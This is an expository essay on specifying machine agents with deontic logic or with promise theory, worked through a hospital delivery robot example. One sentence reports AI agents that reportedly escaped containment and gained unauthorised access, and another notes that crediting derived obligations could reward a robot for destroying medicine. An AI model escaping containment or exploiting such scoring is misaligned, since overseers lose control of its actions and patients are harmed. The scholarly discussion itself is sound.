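# Promises and obligations as ways to specify what a machine agent should do

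## Obligations, promises and the task of specifying a machine agent

A machine agent is a program or robot that chooses many of its own actions, without a person directing each step. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates one has to state how it should behave, and there are two established ways to do this. One is to list what the agent must do, may do and must not do. Philosophers developed deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, to make reasoning about such lists exact. The other is to record what the agent has committed to do, and to whom, as in promise theory and the theory of social commitments, both from computer science. The two approaches describe much of the same conduct, but some advocates of promises maintain that they are the better foundation. The choice matters both to ordinary software engineering and to machine ethics, the attempt to build moral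 considerations into machines' decisions.

### A delivery by noon

In an invented example, a robot carries medicines around a hospital. It has told a nurse in a message that it will deliver a medicine to the ward by 12:00 if the pharmacy hands it over by 11:30. A hospital rule forbids the robot from entering the isolation corridor. The pharmacy hands the medicine over in time and the robot sets off. At 11:40 a cleaning machine blocks the usual route, and the only other way to the ward is through the isolation corridor.

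Two obstacles now stand between the robot and the ward. The cleaning machine is a physical constraint, since the robot cannot drive through it under any instructions. The corridor rule is a norm, meaning a standard of conduct that an agent can meet or violate. The corridor is open, so the robot could break the rule by driving through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) makes the same distinction by comparing obligation with necessity. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but "Obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen."

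With a norm, unlike a wall, the engineer has to decide what should happen after somebody breaks it. One way to avoid the question is to lock the corridor. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, calls this regimentation, which means building a system so that violating a norm is impossible. He accepts it where one engineer builds the whole system from cooperating parts. He thinks it misguided as a general policy, because in an open system different owners supply the agents and the engineer does not control how each of them works. A lock is also crude, because it keeps the robot out even when a doctor wants it to go through.

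### Obligation, permission and prohibition

An obligation is what an agent ought to do or bring about, whether or not it agreed to it. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. A permission, in the standard logic, is the absence of an obligation to the contrary. The robot therefore has an obligation to stay out of the isolation corridor. If no rule mentions the service lift, the robot has permission to use it or leave it alone. Logicians call such an act optional.

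This scheme sorts every act into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, impermissible or optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds versions of it in Ockham and, quite explicitly, in Leibniz. The sorting works only if no agent is ever obligated both to do something and not to do it, which is harder to assume in a busy hospital than in a quiet one.

Suppose the hospital's rules never mention the visitors' lift. By the standard definition, the robot may use it because nothing forbids it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, the central figure in modern deontic logic, suspected that permission was sometimes more than the absence of a prohibition. Gustafsson (2020), in *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive*, gives an example involving personal commands. A child whose parents have never told it not to smoke cannot plausibly claim that they gave permission.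 Whoever writes rules for a machine has to decide in advance whether it may do things the rules don't mention, because they won't mention most of what it could do.

### Promises and commitments

In promise theory, a promise is an intention that an agent has made public. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) lists its parts as a promiser, a promisee, and a body that describes what the promise covers and how much of it. There must also be some record or utterance that others can observe.

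In this usage, a promise does not require a mind. For example, the coloured bands on a resistor sold as 500 ohms to within 5% express a promise about its resistance. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, warns against reading too many human qualities into the vocabulary. The robot's message to the nurse is a promise only in the sense that it makes known what the robot is set to do.

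Burgess's basic rule reads: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." The robot can promise how it will drive but not that the pharmacy will be on time, which is why the message contains an "if". The corridor rule looks stranger under this principle, because the managers who wrote it were trying to settle the robot's behaviour rather than their own. In promise theory, an imposition is an attempt to induce behaviour in another agent without its prior agreement. Burgess compares it to throwing a ball to someone without arranging the throw first. On this account, the corridor rule governs the robot's behaviour only if the robot promises to follow it.

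Promise theorists deliberately separate promises from obligations. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) explains that promising is unproblematic among autonomous agents, whereas imposing an obligation on another agent may impair that agent's autonomy. The paper concedes that this objection depends on a conception of obligation that is open to question. The objection fits orders better than moral duties, which need no one to issue them.

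Singh uses "commitment" to mean a public relation that binds a debtor to a creditor to bring something about if a condition holds. Here the robot is the debtor and the nurse is the creditor. The patient stands to gain most but is neither debtor nor creditor. Similarly, in one of Singh's examples, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The hospital is what Singh calls the organisational context, the body that backs the arrangement and may penalise a debtor that defaults, as eBay might penalise a seller who never ships the goods.

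The creditor, here the nurse, has a claim against the robot. The nurse can release the robot from its obligation if the doctor cancels the prescription, and has grounds for complaint if the medicine fails to arrive. In promise theory, a promisee may judge that the robot broke its promise and trust it less next time, but the theory does not start from any claim that the promisee holds against the promiser.

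A commitment also exists independently of what either party has in mind. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticket holder, though it could not have the goal of boarding them all. Similarly, if a fault deleted the noon delivery from the robot's task list, the commitment to the nurse would still stand.

The word "commitment" can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. Bergstra and Burgess use it for an intention that an agent has privately settled on, which Singh calls a psychological commitment. Researchers on multiagent systems (systems of several interacting agents) now mostly use the word on its own to mean a social commitment.

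Singh grants that an active commitment corresponds to a directed obligation, one that an agent owes to somebody in particular, but he insists that the two differ. A commitment arises from the debtor's own communications, while a designer can insert an obligation by fiat. The parties can also release a commitment or transfer it to someone else, and it lacks the moral overtone of "obligation".

### Machine ethics and where these ideas came from

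*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes its field as integrating moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. The hospital robot shows that this involves two jobs. Somebody has to decide what the robot ought to do when one patient's need for a medicine conflicts with the safety of an isolation ward, and somebody has to write that decision in a form a machine can apply. Deontic logic helps with the writing. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) explicitly favors no ethical theory over another. Its method would let a hospital combine a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller with a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

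Bergstra and Burgess make a moral argument for promises. Computers cannot feel ethical responsibility, they write, so reducing promises to obligations seems neither philosophically satisfactory nor technically correct. This argument is weak as it stands, because they also say that a resistor makes promises, and a resistor cannot feel sincere. If a promise does not require an accompanying feeling, an obligation presumably does not require one either.

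Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of obligation in 1926, but Hilpinen and McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, date the full emergence of the modern field to von Wright's work in the early 1950s, especially a 1951 paper. That first system applied to kinds of act, such as attending, rather than to sentences. As a result, it could not express the violation of an obligation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*. Later logicians quickly changed this. In artificial intelligence, Singh's 1991 memo *Social and Psychological Commitments in Multiagent Systems* separated commitments between agents from an agent's commitment to its own plans. Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 to explain CFEngine, software that had managed data-centre computers since 1993, and in reaction to the deontic reasoning then common in research on distributed agents.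 Two years later, Bringsjord and colleagues instead embraced deontic logic, proposing that robots perform only those actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Agents built on language models have since revived the subject. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Burgess applies promise theory to incidents in which AI agents reportedly escaped their containment and gained unauthorised access, and asks who should answer for the damage.

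### What "better primitive" can mean

Most deontic logicians take obligation as their primitive, the notion they leave undefined and use to define permission and prohibition. Von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1957) starts from permission instead. If each notion can be defined from the other, the choice is a matter of convenience.

Gustafsson denies that permission is just the absence of an obligation to the contrary. On his view, calling an act morally permissible implies that there is a moral law and that the act conforms to it, but denying that an act is obligatory does not. In a world without any moral law, nothing would be obligatory, but nothing would be permissible either. He would make permissibility the primitive and call an act obligatory when it is permissible to do it and impermissible not to. This definition rules out, by the meaning of the words alone, any dilemma in which an agent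 ought to do something and also ought not to do it. Anyone who thinks a robot might face such a dilemma will hesitate to accept the definition.

The claim that promises are a better primitive than obligations combines three questions: whether obligations can be built from promises, whether people should write specifications in terms of promises, and whether an agent specified that way is easier to predict. These questions need separate answers. In digital electronics, for example, an engineer can build every logic circuit from a single type of gate, but it does not follow that programmers should write their requirements in terms of that gate, or that a machine described that way is easier to predict.

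Promises might explain obligations, or obligations might explain promises. Bergstra and Burgess call promises the simpler and perhaps "the more primitive concept", because one can imagine a world without obligations but hardly a world without promising. In their sketch of how promises explain obligations, the hospital that issues its corridor rule in effect promises everyone the rule addresses that it will act as if each of them had promised to comply. The rival view, which they call obligationism, holds that the whole content of a promise is the obligation it creates. Such explanations can easily become circular, as von Wright's thoughts on permission show. He suggested that to permit something might be to make a sort of promise not to interfere, so that a hospital that permits the robot to use a lift promises not to stop it. He then added that one might view this promise as a prohibition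 that the permission-giver lays on itself, which leads back to deontic notions. Commitments are another candidate for the central notion. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, offers them as a step towards unifying the normative concepts.

Another question is which notion can express more requirements. The corridor rule is hard to express as a promise, because it applies even to a robot that arrived this morning and has promised nothing. Burgess (2005), in *An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation*, nevertheless maintains that the authorisations and obligations found in computer management all translate into promises. The noon delivery is hard to express fully in a simple logic of obligation. "The robot ought to deliver the medicine by noon" leaves out the nurse, and so doesn't show who may release the robot from the obligation.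 Logicians have extended the basic systems in many directions, so a fair comparison requires specifying which deontic logic is being used.

Engineers mostly want to know which notion gives better control and prediction. Bergstra and Burgess argue that a promise comes from a single source, which has the information and the self-control to resolve clashes among its own promises. Obligations can come from many sources at once, and the agent under them cannot resolve a clash without talking to all of them. This argument has some merit. The infection-control team and the nurse may never have compared their demands, and a robot that had promised to satisfy both would at least hold both promises in one place, though it would still be stuck at 11:40. Publishing an intention also does not guarantee that the agent will act on it. In the 2005 paper, Burgess postponed this problem by assuming that agents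 always keep their promises, but an engineer soon has to deal with it.

How useful a promise is depends largely on who controls the robot. A hospital that commissions its own robot can ask the engineers to prove that it will stay out of the corridor, or have them fit the lock. A hospital that admits robots from several suppliers may have little to go on except what each supplier publishes about its robot's behaviour. For that hospital, a promise to keep out of the corridor is probably more useful than a rule that the supplier's software may never have incorporated.

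## Writing a requirement as an obligation

To prove that the robot will stay out of the isolation corridor, engineers need the corridor rule written as a formula and fixed rules for drawing conclusions from it. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the simplest system that provides both. It has well-known faults, and many later logics are easiest to understand as repairs to it.

### Standard deontic logic

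SDL takes the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if" and adds one symbol, O, for "it is obligatory that". The symbol goes in front of a whole sentence. If c stands for "the robot is in the isolation corridor" and ¬ means "not", the corridor rule is O¬c. In symbols, the standard definitions of permission and prohibition become:

- p is permissible when ¬O¬p holds.
- p is impermissible when O¬p holds.

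The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three principles that SDL adds to ordinary logic, which for convenience can have these names:

- Distribution: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- No conflicts: Op → ¬O¬p
- Necessitation: if p is provable, so is Op

Distribution lets an engineer derive one obligation from others. Suppose it is obligatory that the robot delivers the medicine, and obligatory that if it delivers the medicine, it logs the delivery. Then it is obligatory that the robot logs the delivery, so the hospital doesn't have to write that requirement down separately.

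Under the no-conflicts principle, the robot cannot be obligated both to stay out of the corridor and to go in. If a hospital's rules require both, the hospital cannot state them all in SDL without contradiction.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. For example, the robot ought to be either in the corridor or not in the corridor, which is an obligation it cannot fail to meet. Few people have defended the rule except on the ground that it puts SDL into a well-studied family of logics. The rule also implies that something is always obligatory, even before any rational agent existed. This is a strange claim about obligation, but it does no harm in the specification of a delivery robot.

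Logicians explain what these formulas mean with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. For any given world, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory in the given world happens. A sentence is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it is true in at least one, and impermissible if it is true in none. There must always be at least one acceptable world. This rules out conflicts, since if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that world. The actual world need not be acceptable, so SDL can describe a robot that is in the corridor and ought not to be.

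Some ordinary requirements don't fit SDL, which has only one strength of requirement. Suppose the hospital writes that the robot ought to use the service lift but may use the ramp instead. If O stands for "ought" and the standard permission operator stands for "may", this is a contradiction, because permission to avoid the lift means that using the lift is not obligatory. SDL also cannot represent a rulebook that leaves something's status open, since it is a theorem that everything is obligatory, impermissible or optional. One remedy is to add an operator for "according to the hospital's rules", so that the rules need not settle the status of, say, the visitors' lift. Rules about what to do after a breach cause a more serious problem, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963.

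Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found ways to define O using necessity and one special sentence. In Anderson's version, p is obligatory if, necessarily, whenever p is false someone is liable to a sanction. A programmer might like this definition because a single "violation" flag replaces the apparatus of obligation. It is less convincing as an explanation of obligation. If the flag means that somebody has failed in an obligation, the definition is circular. If it means liability to punishment, the definition implies that a corridor rule nobody enforces is not an obligation.

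### Ross's paradox

In SDL, if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. This follows because necessitation makes "if p then q" obligatory, and distribution then gives "if Op then Oq". An "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is, so "the robot delivers the medicine" implies "the robot delivers the medicine or destroys it". Therefore, if the robot ought to deliver the medicine, it also ought to deliver it or destroy it, and it can apparently meet this second obligation by dropping the medicine into an incinerator.

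Alf Ross published this puzzle in 1941, with an example that infers from "someone ought to post a letter" that they ought to post it or burn it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) attributes the puzzle to the assumption that obligations are closed under classical consequence, meaning that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the inference in a set of tests for language models as a case where SDL and ordinary judgement diverge, so it isn't obvious which answer should count as correct.

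One reply is that the conclusion is true, but that someone who knows the robot ought to deliver the medicine would mislead people by saying only that it ought to deliver it or destroy it. Hector-Neri Castañeda defended SDL along these lines. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attributed the paradox to an elementary confusion. In SDL, an obligation to "deliver it or destroy it" doesn't imply that both options are acceptable, though it is easy to hear it that way. The robot delivers the medicine in every acceptable world, so if it can't both deliver and destroy it, destroying it is impermissible.

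*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) denies that there is a paradox. In ASP, or answer set programming, the engineer writes rules and the computer finds the situations that satisfy them. The paper argues that nobody modelling real knowledge would add "or burn it" without some basis. That is sensible advice to programmers, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the inference. The paper's encoding is also doubtful, because it has one rule that mailing leads to posting and another that mailing leads to burning. Together they mean that mailing leads to both, which is a much stronger claim than that it leads to one or the other.

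Other logicians give up the principle that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. Frank Jackson and Lou Goble both built logics without it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) blocks the inference in a program. The program generates different ways of marking a list of actions as obligatory or not, and penalises any that leaves out mailing the letter. The result contains an obligation to mail the letter but none to burn it. Kit Fine interprets a command through the actions that exactly comply with it. Only delivering complies with "deliver", whereas delivering and destroying each comply with "deliver or destroy", a difference that SDL doesn't represent.

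Dropping the principle would also deal with a related puzzle, Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose the robot ought to clean up medicine that someone has spilled. If an engineer writes this as "it ought to be that someone has spilled medicine and the robot cleans it up", SDL implies that someone ought to have spilled medicine. Castañeda answered that the requirement is conditional, meaning that if there is a spill, the robot ought to clean it up.

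The problem with dropping the principle is that engineers rely on it. If the robot ought to deliver the medicine and get a signature, they want to conclude that it ought to deliver the medicine. For most purposes it seems better to keep the inference and be careful with the results. Ross's conclusion, that the robot ought to deliver the medicine or burn it, is harmless if the software only checks the robot against the rules the hospital wrote. But if the software also gives the robot credit for each derived obligation it meets, a robot that burns the medicine scores better than one that loses it.

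### Whose obligation is it?

"It ought to be that the medicine is on the ward by noon" is true if the medicine is there by noon in every acceptable world, whether the robot, a porter or the nurse brings it. The sentence does not mention the robot, and it does not identify who failed if the medicine is not there by noon.

The obvious repair is to add an operator for "the robot brings it about that". This operator lets us distinguish between similar requirements. "It ought to be that the robot does not bring it about that the door is open" only forbids the robot to open the door, whereas "It ought to be that the robot brings it about that the door is not open" may also require it to stop other people from opening the door. Philosophers call this treatment the Meinong–Chisholm reduction. It defines what an agent ought to do as whatever it ought to be that the agent does.

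John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, objected to this reduction with a gambling example. Somebody has $5 and can either keep it or gamble it, ending up with $10 or nothing. If more money is better, the best world is one where they gamble and win. So it ought to be that they gamble, and by the reduction they ought to gamble. That is bad advice, because they can choose to gamble but can't choose to win. Critics replied that other interpretations of "ought to be" might escape the problem, and that similar cases arise where nobody is acting. The example still shows why an engineer should not judge a robot's options by their best possible outcomes.

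Horty's alternative uses stit ("sees to it that") logic, a logic of agency that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in the 1980s. Stit logic represents time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree where the future may branch, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Several histories pass through 11:40 in the hospital, and "the medicine will arrive by noon" is true on some of them and false on others.

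A choice, in this logic, is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has acted. The robot can choose to wait or to enter the corridor, but it cannot choose a single history, because the cleaning machine's behaviour also affects what happens. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) states the conditions on choices:

- Every history through a moment belongs to exactly one of the agent's choices at that moment.
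- Any combination of choices by different agents is possible, so no agent can prevent another from making one of its choices at the same moment.
- An agent cannot choose now between two histories that only separate later.

The condition about combinations is an idealisation. Machines in a narrow passage get in each other's way, so an engineer may have to describe their choices as attempts ("try to enter") for the condition to hold.

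The robot sees to it that p if p is true on every history its choice allows. By waiting, it sees to it that it stays out of the corridor, but not that the medicine arrives by noon, because the cleaning machine might not move. On this definition, the robot also sees to anything already settled, such as the hospital having a corridor. A stricter version, deliberative stit, excludes these cases.

In the usual deontic versions of stit, an agent ought to see to something only if one of its choices would guarantee it. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) call this principle ("ought implies can") a central theorem. Before the pharmacy hands over the medicine, no choice open to the hospital's robot guarantees delivery by noon, so the robot has no obligation to see to it. At most, it is obliged to do its own part. Burgess's rule that an agent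 can promise only its own behaviour leads to much the same conclusion.

### Horty's dominance ought

Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, proposed to derive what an agent ought to do by comparing its choices, and developed the idea in a 2001 book. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, sets out the definition for agents with finitely many choices, and it comes to this:

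1. Give every history a number that measures how good it is.
2. Treat each combination of choices by the other agents as a state that the agent does not control.
3. Compare the agent's choices one state at a time. A choice weakly dominates another if, in every state, each of its outcomes is at least as good as each outcome of the other. It strictly dominates the other if the reverse is not also true.
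4. Call a choice optimal if no other choice strictly dominates it.
5. The agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal choice guarantees p.

The robot at 11:40 can wait or enter the corridor, and the cleaning machine can move or stay. Suppose the four histories have these values:

| | Machine moves | Machine stays |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 8 | 5 |
| Robot enters | 3 | 2 |

Waiting is better than entering by 8 to 3 if the machine moves and by 5 to 2 if it stays. Waiting therefore strictly dominates entering and is the only optimal choice. It guarantees that the robot does not enter the corridor, so the robot ought not to enter.

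Only comparisons within a column matter. If waiting behind a stationary machine were worth 2.5, waiting would still dominate, even though the robot could get 3 by entering when the machine moves.

If the 5 is changed to 1, perhaps because the patient urgently needs the medicine, waiting is still better if the machine moves, but entering is better by 2 to 1 if it stays. Neither choice dominates, so both are optimal. Entering doesn't guarantee that the robot stays out, so the robot no longer has an obligation to stay out. It has no obligation to enter either.

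A logic based only on the best world would still require the robot to wait, because the highest value in the table is still 8. This is the same mistake as in the gambling case. Paul Bartha explains in his review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that dominance avoids this mistake because gambling does not turn out better than refraining in every circumstance.

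Shea-Blymyer also defines conditional obligations, which compare only the histories where some condition holds. With the 5 changed to 1, the robot ought to enter if the machine stays and ought not to enter if the machine moves. Both conclusions are correct, but they don't help the robot much if it can't tell whether the machine is about to move.

### Is a derived obligation still a rule?

The dominance ought agrees with the hospital's corridor rule for the original values, but no longer does when one value changes from 5 to 1. The rule had no numbers in it, so the managers who wrote it could reasonably say that they meant it to apply in both cases.

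The source of an obligation makes little difference to its logic. In some stit models, the modeller marks certain choices as ideal without assigning any values. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of two cyclists riding towards each other in Britain. They will avoid a collision if both keep left or if both keep right, and nothing about the outcomes favours either side. The obligation to keep left comes from traffic law. In an earlier paper, *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), van Berkel and Lyon proved that exactly the same formulas are valid whether the models mark ideal choices directly or derive obligations from numerical values by dominance. Their proof includes a method for constructing numbers that reproduce any pattern of marked choices.

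So an engineer could always keep the corridor rule by choosing suitable numbers, for example by making entering worth −100 whatever the machine does. But then the numbers only encode a decision that the managers have already made. The equivalence is about which formulas are valid, not about what the hospital should do when somebody revises the estimate of how bad a delay would be. That revision could remove an obligation derived from the estimates, but it wouldn't change a rule that marks entering as forbidden.

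A corridor rule is partly meant to settle the matter in advance, so that the robot does not reconsider it at 11:40. An obligation that the robot recalculates for each situation does not do this, and is closer to a verdict than to a rule. It could still help the managers test whether their rule is sensible, or guide the robot where they have written no rule.

In machine ethics, *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) puts constraints on actions directly into the model instead of ranking outcomes. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues combine Horty's value-based operator with another stit operator meant to capture rule-based ethics. They worry that either kind of theory alone could lead a machine to actions that human values would not always justify.

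### Obligations from expected value

Dominance doesn't select an option when each is better in some state, as in most hard decisions. Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic, presented in *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), gives an answer in these cases. It combines obligation with a logic of what agents know and how actions change that knowledge. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) had already brought expected value into stit logic, but Cignarale's logic is the first to derive obligations in this kind of framework.

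Each possible world has a number for how desirable it is. For each available action, the logic averages the numbers of the worlds the agent would consider possible after taking it, giving each world equal weight. The agent ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher average.

Suppose the robot has no idea whether the cleaning machine will move. With the original values, waiting averages 6.5 and entering averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 1 lowers the average for waiting to 4.5, which is still higher than 2.5. The robot therefore still ought to wait, whereas under dominance the same change removed that obligation.

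It depends, though, on treating "moves" and "stays" as equally likely. If the machine had less than a one in six chance of moving, entering would have the higher expected value. Cignarale leaves unequal probabilities to future work, and a hospital would need the method to handle them before using it for anything important.

The logic was designed for cases like the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and rescuers can block only one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking either shaft saves five on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither. An approach based on the best worlds would imply that they should block a shaft, since all ten miners survive only in worlds where the rescuers guess correctly. Dominance would not rank any option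 above another, because for any two options, the one that saves more miners depends on which shaft they are in.

Another of Cignarale's examples is closer to the robot's work. Alice must choose a drug for a patient. One drug almost always works unless the patient has an allergy, and the other works 40% of the time regardless. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the model gives the first drug an expected value of 50 and she ought to choose it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells her, the first drug's value falls to 0 and Alice ought to choose the second. Bethany therefore ought to tell her. An advantage of the model is that this duty to inform follows from the calculation, so nobody had to write it in. A drawback is that the value of 50 assumes a 50% chance of the allergy, however rare it may be.

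If waiting and entering had equal averages, the robot would have an obligation to do each, whereas under Horty's dominance account it would have no obligation to do either. The logic does not yet have operators for permission or prohibition, so the corridor rule has to be written as an obligation to do something else.

One of the published axioms, which concerns obligations under a negated condition, also needs correcting. As printed, it implies that an agent ought to perform any action it can perform, including blocking a shaft in the miners' puzzle. The definition of obligation does not have this consequence. Adding the requirement that the action has the highest expected value fixes the axiom.

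### To whom, and why

Lyon and van Berkel introduce their obligation operator with the example of a woman who ought to attend a concert, for instance "because she made a promise to a friend". Their formula includes the woman and the concert, but the friend and the promise appear only in the English explanation. The formula therefore doesn't show that the friend can cancel the obligation and a stranger can't.

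The stit formula for the noon delivery includes the robot but still leaves out the nurse, and assigning values to outcomes doesn't add her. The value of 8 for waiting while the machine moves may include her convenience along with the patient's health and the safety of the isolation ward, but it gives her no claim of her own. Similarly, in Cignarale's logic Bethany ought to speak up, but it isn't settled whether she owes this to Alice or to the patient.

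These logics also leave out how an obligation arose. The formula O¬c is the same whether the infection-control team issued the corridor rule, the robot's supplier agreed to it, or an engineer typed it in by mistake. An engineer who finds the formula in an old specification can work out all its consequences and still not know whether it is safe to delete. A stit logic with operators for past and future can express separately that the robot sent the nurse a message earlier, but it does not connect the message to the obligation, so withdrawing the message would leave the obligation in place.

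Logicians, including Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh in 1995, have studied directed obligations, which run from a bearer to a counterparty. A formula for a directed obligation would include the nurse as the counterparty. But explaining why the robot's message bound it to the nurse requires an account of what the message did.

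## Writing a requirement as a promise

The nurse can plan around the robot's message, but promise theory doesn't assume that the message binds the robot. A specification in this style lists each agent's announcements about its own behaviour.

Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *Promise Theory*, give a procedure for writing requirements as promises. The engineer first identifies the agents, meaning the parts of the system that can change or act independently, and then works out which promises they must make for the whole system to behave as intended. "The medicine must be on the ward by noon" is not yet a promise, because no single agent controls whether it happens. The engineer has to divide it into things that the pharmacy, the robot or the nurse can do. The remaining steps are to plan for promises that fail, remove conflicts and assess the outcomes.

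### The parts of a promise

Besides a promiser, a promisee and a body, every promise has a scope. In the standard notation, an arrow runs from the promiser to the promisee and carries the body as a label:

Robot —(+d)→ Nurse

The body, here d, has a type (medicine delivery) and a constraint (arrival on the ward by 12:00). The promise is inexact because the robot could keep it by arriving at 11:45 or at 11:55. An exact promise would allow only one outcome.

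The scope is the set of agents that know about the promise. By default it contains the promiser and the promisee, but the promisee can be outside it. In an earlier paper, Bergstra and Burgess describe someone who plans a surprise birthday party for a friend and mentions it to a third person. That counts as a promise to the friend, who knows nothing about it. In the hospital, a pharmacist outside the scope of the robot's promise can't take it into account when planning.

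Repeating a promise does not create a second one. If a network fault makes the robot send its message twice, it has still promised only one delivery. If the patient needs two doses, the robot has to make two promises with different labels.

### Offers and acceptances

The plus sign in +d marks an offer, and a minus sign marks an acceptance. The nurse's promise to receive the delivery is therefore:

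Nurse —(−d)→ Robot

The robot's offer doesn't imply the nurse's acceptance, because the robot cannot make promises for the nurse. According to Burgess, one agent can be expected to influence another only if both keep their promises.

If the offer and the acceptance differ, only their overlap takes effect. Suppose the robot offers to arrive between 11:45 and 12:15, and the nurse accepts deliveries between 11:30 and 12:00. The overlap runs from 11:45 to 12:00. If the robot arrives at 12:10 and finds nobody there, the delivery fails even though both have kept their promises.

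The two agents also need to mean the same thing by their words. Burgess compares two small machine vocabularies, one with the words SEND, RECEIVE, SEEK, FORWARD and BACK, and the other with PUT, GET and APPEND. PUT translates as SEND and GET as RECEIVE, while APPEND needs SEEK, FORWARD and SEND together. Nothing in the second vocabulary corresponds to BACK, so the second can be translated into the first, but the first can't be fully translated into the second. In the hospital, "to the ward" might mean the ward door in the robot's software but the treatment room to the nurse. Burgess adds that two agents running the same language model won't necessarily understand each other, because each works from its own context.

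### Conditional promises

The robot's message to the nurse is +d|m, where the vertical bar means "if" and m stands for the pharmacy's supply of the medicine by 11:30. This does not yet count as a promise, because it gives the nurse no information about the condition. A robot could send the same message without having contacted the pharmacy.

*Promise Theory* gives two ways to complete a conditional promise. If the promiser controls the condition, it can promise that too. Otherwise it can promise that it is getting what it needs from somebody else. The robot does the latter by also promising the nurse −m, meaning it will take the medicine from the pharmacy. The nurse now has something close to an ordinary promise of delivery, though perhaps a less trustworthy one, because it also depends on the pharmacy. "I'll deliver it if I can" remains empty because nobody has promised anything about the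 condition.

Conditional promises can also block each other. Suppose the pharmacy will release the medicine only after the nurse has prepared the patient, and the nurse will prepare the patient only after the pharmacy has released the medicine. Nothing happens until one of them acts without waiting for the other.

### The noon delivery in ten promises

Burgess's pattern for a supplier, a courier and a client fits the hospital well. In the table, m is the pharmacy's handover of the medicine by 11:30, and d is the delivery of the medicine to the ward by 12:00.

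| Promiser | Promisee | Body | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Robot | +m | The pharmacy will hand over the medicine. |
| Robot | Pharmacy | −m | The robot will collect it. |
| Robot | Pharmacy | +d | The robot will deliver it. |
| Pharmacy | Robot | −d | The pharmacy will use the robot's delivery service. |
| Robot | Nurse | +d\|m | The robot will deliver the medicine if the pharmacy supplies it. |
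| Robot | Nurse | −m | The robot is relying on the pharmacy for the medicine. |
| Nurse | Robot | −d | The nurse will receive the delivery. |
| Pharmacy | Nurse | +m\|d | The pharmacy will supply the ward if the robot delivers. |
| Pharmacy | Nurse | −d | The pharmacy is relying on the robot for delivery. |
| Nurse | Pharmacy | −m | The nurse will accept the medicine from the pharmacy. |

The nurse's promise to receive the delivery is the easiest acceptance to forget. Without it, the pharmacy could hand over the medicine on time and the robot could reach the ward at 11:50 with nobody there to take it. The patient would go without the medicine even though the pharmacy and the robot had kept all their promises. The formula "the robot ought to see to it that the medicine is on the ward by noon" does not show that anyone has to be there.

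If the robot hasn't promised the pharmacy that it will accept the medicine, the medicine stays on the counter. The robot's −m to the nurse only passes on information. Without that promise, the medicine could still arrive, but the nurse would have little reason to expect it.

A longer chain of couriers needs a longer specification, because each new courier makes promises to its neighbours and to the client, and the promises to the client have to mention the other couriers. Burgess estimates that the work needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. He accepts that people often trust the chain because checking all of it would take too much work.

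Burgess (2026), in *Quantitative Promise Theory*, puts the total time for a chain between its longest single step and the sum of all its steps. If the pharmacy needs 10 minutes, the robot 15 and the nurse 5, the total is between 15 and 30 minutes. The robot can't leave before it has the medicine and the nurse can't start before the robot arrives, so the hospital should plan for 30 minutes, plus some time for the agents to notice that each step has finished.

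The cleaning machine does not appear in the table, although it can stop the delivery. According to *Promise Theory*, a third party can disrupt a promise only if the promise depended on that party in some way. The blocked route at 11:40 therefore shows that the engineer left out a condition. To fix this, the engineer can have the cleaning machine promise to move aside on request and have the robot promise to rely on this. The advice is useful after a failure, but it doesn't help an engineer find missing conditions in advance.

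### Impositions and the corridor rule

The managers' corridor rule is an imposition, because they made it without the robot's agreement. Impositions range from hints and requests to commands. *Promise Theory* defines an obligation as an imposition with a penalty for not complying, which is narrower than the ordinary idea of what an agent ought to do. Like Anderson's sanction-based definition, it leaves out rules that nobody enforces.

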